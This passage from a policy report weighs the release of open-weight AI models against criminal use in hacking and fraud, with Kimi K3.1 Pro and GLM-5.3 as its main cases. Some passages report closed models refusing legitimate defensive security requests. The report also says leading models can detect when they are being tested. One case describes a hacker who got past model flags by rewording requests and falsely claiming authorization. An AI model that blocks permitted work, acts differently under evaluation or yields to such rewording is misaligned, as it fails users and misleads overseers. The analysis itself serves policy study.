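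An expiry date is necessary because the baseline changes quickly. The capability lag in hacking is only about four to seven months, so a comparison made on the day of release may be out of date within half a year. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends deciding in advance which events should lead to a new evaluation. These could include a much more capable fine-tuned version, better software for running agents or the first working criminal service. The framework also notes that leading models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which is another reason not to rely on a single set of results from before release.

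The baseline is the hardest of the six to check afterward, because nobody can observe what criminals would have done without the model. Comparisons between similar markets could help. Suppose a phishing service uses AI to add pages in new languages. If phishing then rises by 50% in those languages and by 20% in the languages it already supported, AI may explain the 30-percentage-point difference. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new seller who speaks one of the added languages.

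Private use is harder to measure. Download counts include researchers, hobbyists and people who never run the model, while a criminal can copy the weights from someone else without adding to the count. Customer records and AI conversations from seized servers are better evidence, but they usually become available only after the crimes.

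## Deciding whether to release a model's weights

A developer can publish a new model's weights immediately or later, give defenders early access, remove dangerous material from the training data, publish a weaker model, or keep the model on its own servers. Developers often combine these choices. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners helped evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

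### What each choice changes for a criminal

| Choice | Set-up cost | Quality | Risk of being cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Hardware, plus removing the trained refusals | Everything the model can do | Very low on the criminal's own hardware |
| Delayed release | The same, but later | The same, though closed models have improved by then | Very low after release |
| Early access for defenders | The same after release | The same, but some targets have fixed their flaws | High for a stolen defender's account, very low after release |
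| Dangerous training data removed | Higher if the criminal tries to train the ability back in | Lower at the tasks the data taught | Very low |
| Weaker model released | Often lower, since small models run on cheap hardware | Lower at most tasks | Very low |
| Hosted access only | Low, since it takes only an account and perhaps a jailbreak | The best available, if the guardrails allow the task | High if the developer notices |

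Trained refusals add little to a seller's set-up cost. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's tests, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. A seller with 40 customers could recover that by charging each a one-time fee of $30.

Hardware can cost much more. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs at least 18 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If a card rents for $2 an hour, running the model around the clock costs about $26,000 a month. Few fraudsters could justify that, but a seller whose machines could serve 500 customers would need only $52 a month from each to cover this. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would take up about 160 gigabytes compressed the same way, so criminals who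 want to run a capable model privately will probably prefer it.

Hosted access keeps criminals out only if the developer notices them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker seemed to have little skill and had even edited a resume on the attack server. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten requests. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, said the work was authorized and carried on. Newer closed models have stricter guardrails, so they may offer more protection than this case suggests.

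### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service in late October 2026 and promised on the Kimi blog to publish the weights by November 4. The weights were on Hugging Face by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

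Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding and attacking software flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

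Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program with its usual protections switched on. A version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. The older Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

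Removing the data undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The rest apparently came from the model getting better at programming in general, and a developer cannot remove that skill without making the model less useful to everyone.

For a criminal attacking one flaw, the cost per success rises by about 12%. The effect is larger for attacks with many steps. If an attack needed five such successes in a row, each independent of the others, its chance of working would fall from 61% to 35%.

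It is unclear whether further training would restore the hacking ability. Moonshot does not appear to have tested this, and no outside group appears to have published a test. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking with extra training mostly failed, but gpt-oss was a weaker model. Anyone can now retrain K3.1 Pro and measure the change, but outsiders cannot compare the result with the version trained with the security data, because Moonshot did not release that version.

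A criminal may have little reason to retrain K3.1 Pro. Moonshot itself reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, better than the released K3.1 Pro. Retraining would be worth the trouble only if it made K3.1 Pro clearly better than a model the criminal could already download.

Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a weaker assurance than it seems, because those closed models have guardrails and a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro can run without any. The risk of crime depends on the best model that criminals can actually use, and an open-weight model can improve on that even if several closed models are more capable. On Moonshot's test, the DeepSeek model that was already available did better than K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot's stated rule does not require comparing a new model with what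 criminals can already use.

### The case against permanent release

The strongest argument against publishing weights is that it gives sellers of criminal services a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that hacking ability in open-weight models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

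GLM-5.3's ability to attack software is also substantial. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. On 100 other tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2, an older open-weight model, solved none of these tasks, so it was not a substitute for GLM-5.3.

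The economics of criminal services support much of this argument. With open weights available, criminal sellers lose less when an AI provider cuts them off, and sellers with many customers benefit most. But the advantage isn't permanent, even though the weights can't be recalled. GPT-J 6B, the model behind some early criminal chatbots, is still available, but hardly anyone would pay for it now. A hacking model also loses value as companies fix the flaws it can find.

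Unlike hacking, scams exploit loneliness and trust, which software updates can't fix. A model that can hold a convincing conversation for several weeks may therefore stay useful to a scam compound for years. Saxe expects criminals to fine-tune open-weight models to run long romance and investment scams with little supervision. The argument about permanence may apply more to fraud than to hacking, although most release tests focus on hacking.

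### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights can point out that criminals already get what they need from closed models. Examples include the hacker in Addis Ababa, the affiliates who used Claude Opus through OpenRouter, and the scam workers who used ChatGPT every day. A downloadable model would have given them little extra benefit.

Closed models sometimes refuse to help defenders. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, because closed models had failed to help with the defense. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused requests for security work from the letter writer's team. A company under attack may not have time to apply for a vetted account.

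Z.ai made a similar argument for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, as Baptista and Chen reported. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute made a political argument, saying that the clearest reason to support open models was to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, according to an October 2026 Newsroom America article on the dispute over GLM-5.3.

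There is strong evidence that criminals use closed models, but it reflects the guardrails in place when it was collected. If closed models become harder to misuse, a downloadable model will add more to what criminals can do and limit how much stricter guardrails can achieve. Downloadable models also help defenders, but unevenly. A company with security staff can scan its software and fix the flaws it finds, while a small school may not even install the updates it already has, so it faces more attacks with little added protection.

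Commercial interests make this dispute harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. Jensen Huang wants more open American models, and the company he runs, Nvidia, sells the chips they need. According to Lawfare, a source close to the Trump administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models.

### What one developer's restraint can achieve

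A third view is that restraint is nearly pointless, because another developer will soon release something similar. For example, if Moonshot had published the version of K3.1 Pro that scored 90.5%, criminals would have gained at most 4.8 percentage points over the DeepSeek model on this test.

But the same argument suggests that withholding a model's weights does the public little harm. If a rival's model is just as useful to criminals, it is probably just as useful to defenders and researchers, so they lose little when one developer holds back. The developer loses the most, because its customers may move to the rival, and this makes withholding the weights commercially difficult.

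Restraint is also more effective when several developers practice it, and few companies can build a leading open-weight model. Suppose three could release a dangerous model in the next six months, each with an independent 50% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 87.5%. If one of them decides not to, that chance falls only to 75%. If all three become more cautious and each has a 20% chance of releasing, it falls to 49%. One developer acting alone can delay a release a little, but most of the benefit depends on whether others follow.

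Moonshot's published comparison could help with that. Other developers can see roughly how much hacking ability their models would lose if they removed security data, and customers can ask those developers for the same figures.

### When a delay is worth having

A delay is worth having if its value is above zero:

(h − b) × t + f

Here h is the extra harm per month that the release would cause, and b is the monthly benefit to defenders, researchers and other users. t is the number of months by which the delay actually postpones access, and f is the later harm that defenders prevent by fixing flaws during the delay.

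Suppose that each month after release, a model would cause $10 million of harm and bring $6 million of benefits. The net harm is $4 million a month, so a three-month delay is worth $12 million plus f. If a rival publishes an equivalent model after two weeks, t is only half a month and the delay is worth $2 million plus f. If the benefits are larger than the harm, only f can justify waiting.

The value of delaying a release depends on whether defenders can use the model, or one like it, while criminals cannot. Otherwise the delay only postpones the same attacks. Fasano and colleagues reported that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Those defenders had a useful head start of more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, but finding a flaw does not protect anyone until the software's maker fixes it and users install the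 update.

Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough to test the model and strengthen some safeguards, but probably too short for most organizations to fix what the security partners found, because installing updates takes time. If half of the computers still exposed receive a fix every 30 days, 72% remain exposed after two weeks and about 12% after three months.

Delaying a release by a few months helps most when the model is clearly better at hacking than anything people can already download, and when defenders get it first. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models, so a three-month delay could extend the defenders' head start by roughly half or more. The same delay does much less against fraud because most victims have nothing to update, though banks might use the time to improve their identity checks.

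### Rules and developers' own limits

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, AsiaOne reported in its article on Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to another AsiaOne article, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the controls would cover restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing.

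If the draft takes effect unchanged, the exemption would presumably cover K3.1 Pro's weights, since they are already public. The exemption could also encourage developers to publish weights before the rules are final. A later model with strong hacking skills might need a license, but it is unclear how officials would distinguish a restricted hacking tool from a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

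Beijing has reasons to keep allowing open releases. According to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), they spread Chinese technology abroad and challenge American companies' prices. Webster thinks the government could stop them if it wanted to, and that cyberattacks on Chinese interests might persuade it to.

The United States has no general ban on publishing weights. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Export controls like these could not have withdrawn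 weights that people had already downloaded.

Three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a law could stop an American developer from publishing weights, but it would have little direct effect on a Chinese developer unless China adopted similar rules.

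For now, developers mostly set their own limits, and these differ a good deal.

| Developer | Approach | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Publish weights that do not extend the overall cyber frontier | The permitted level of ability rises whenever closed models improve |
| Z.ai | Delay, test with security partners, then publish | The safeguards are easy to remove afterward |
| OpenAI and Google | Publish some models but keep the most capable ones hosted | Published models still improve over time |
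| Anthropic and OpenAI, for advanced hacking | Require organizations to register for access | Some legitimate defenders have to wait or cannot get in |

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how OpenAI and Google keep some models hosted and release others openly. Moonshot's limit is the easiest to state but may be the least protective in the long run. If a closed model could carry out an extremely damaging attack, the rule would allow Moonshot to publish one nearly as dangerous a few months later. A fixed limit on particular abilities would avoid this problem, but a developer would find it harder to keep to once competitors had passed it.

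### Payments, hosting and marketplaces

Holding back weights affects only crimes that need the model. Action against criminals' payments and services can also reduce crimes that involve no AI.

| Where to act | What it can disrupt | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | Crimes that depend on the new model | Nobody can undo a release, and rivals may publish similar models |
| Payments | Income from many kinds of crime | Criminals move to other payment methods |
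| Hosting | Criminal websites, and large models on rented machines | Sellers change hosts, and small models run at home |
| Marketplaces | Sales between criminals who do not know each other | Trade moves to other channels |

Suppose a group collects $100,000 a month and a new model accounts for $10,000 of that. Keeping the model from the group would cost it at most $10,000. Police pressure that raised its laundering fee from 5% to 15% would cost it the same and also affect groups that don't use AI. Such pressure is hard to keep up, but booter revenue fell sharply after PayPal closed operators' accounts.

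Takedowns have similar strengths and limits. In June 2026, Operation Endgame announced that it had taken down 106 servers and domains belonging to SocGholish, a network that spread malware through fake software updates. Dutch police also cleaned 14,971 websites that the network had used. Uren notes that other services came back after earlier operations: SystemBC within three months, Bumblebee in about five and DanaBot within six.

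Even temporary takedowns cost criminals money. In November 2025, police took down Rhadamanthys, a password-stealing program, and its customers had to find a replacement and rebuild their methods around it. Some brokers have also become stricter about who can buy malware from them, which makes it harder for newcomers to get started. Uren compares takedowns to mowing a lawn because police have to keep doing them.

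Police can repeat a failed takedown or correct a mistaken one, but a developer can't take back weights after publishing them. This is a good reason for care before release, even if action on payments does more to reduce crime overall. Care before release and action on payments can also support each other. Hosting companies that check their customers could still cut off some misuse of K3.1 Pro, because it is so large that most criminals would have to rent machines to run it. They could do much less about a small model that runs on a laptop.

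### Evidence that should change the decision

| Evidence | Favors restraint | Favors release |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with models people can already download | The new model is much better at a task that criminals pay for | It adds little |
| Attempts by outsiders to retrain it | They restore a removed ability cheaply | They fail even with a large budget |
| Customer records from seized services | Many sellers depend on open weights | Sellers do just as well with closed models or without AI |
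| Tests of closed models' guardrails | Criminals cannot easily get the same help elsewhere | The same help is easy to get |
| Speed of repairs | Most affected systems are still exposed | Defenders have fixed most of them |

The comparison with DeepSeek's model favors releasing K3.1 Pro, at least for hacking. The missing retraining test is a reason for caution, but it would be a stronger one if Moonshot had removed a large ability that criminals could not find elsewhere. None of the published results shows how useful the model would be to a scam compound.

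The absence of known attacks soon after a model's release is weak evidence that releasing it was safe. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Nathan Lambert's argument that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the GLM-5.3 model by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights, and that this was a point against banning open models. It is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and criminals may need months to build a service around a new one. A year with no serious attack linked to the model, even in the records of seized criminal services, would be much stronger evidence.

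Most of this evidence arrives after a model's weights are released, so it can only guide decisions about later models. The retraining test is an exception, because a developer can let outsiders run it on the developer's servers before releasing the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service for less than two weeks before the weights came out. A longer hosted period would have given outsiders time to run the test while Moonshot could still withhold the weights.
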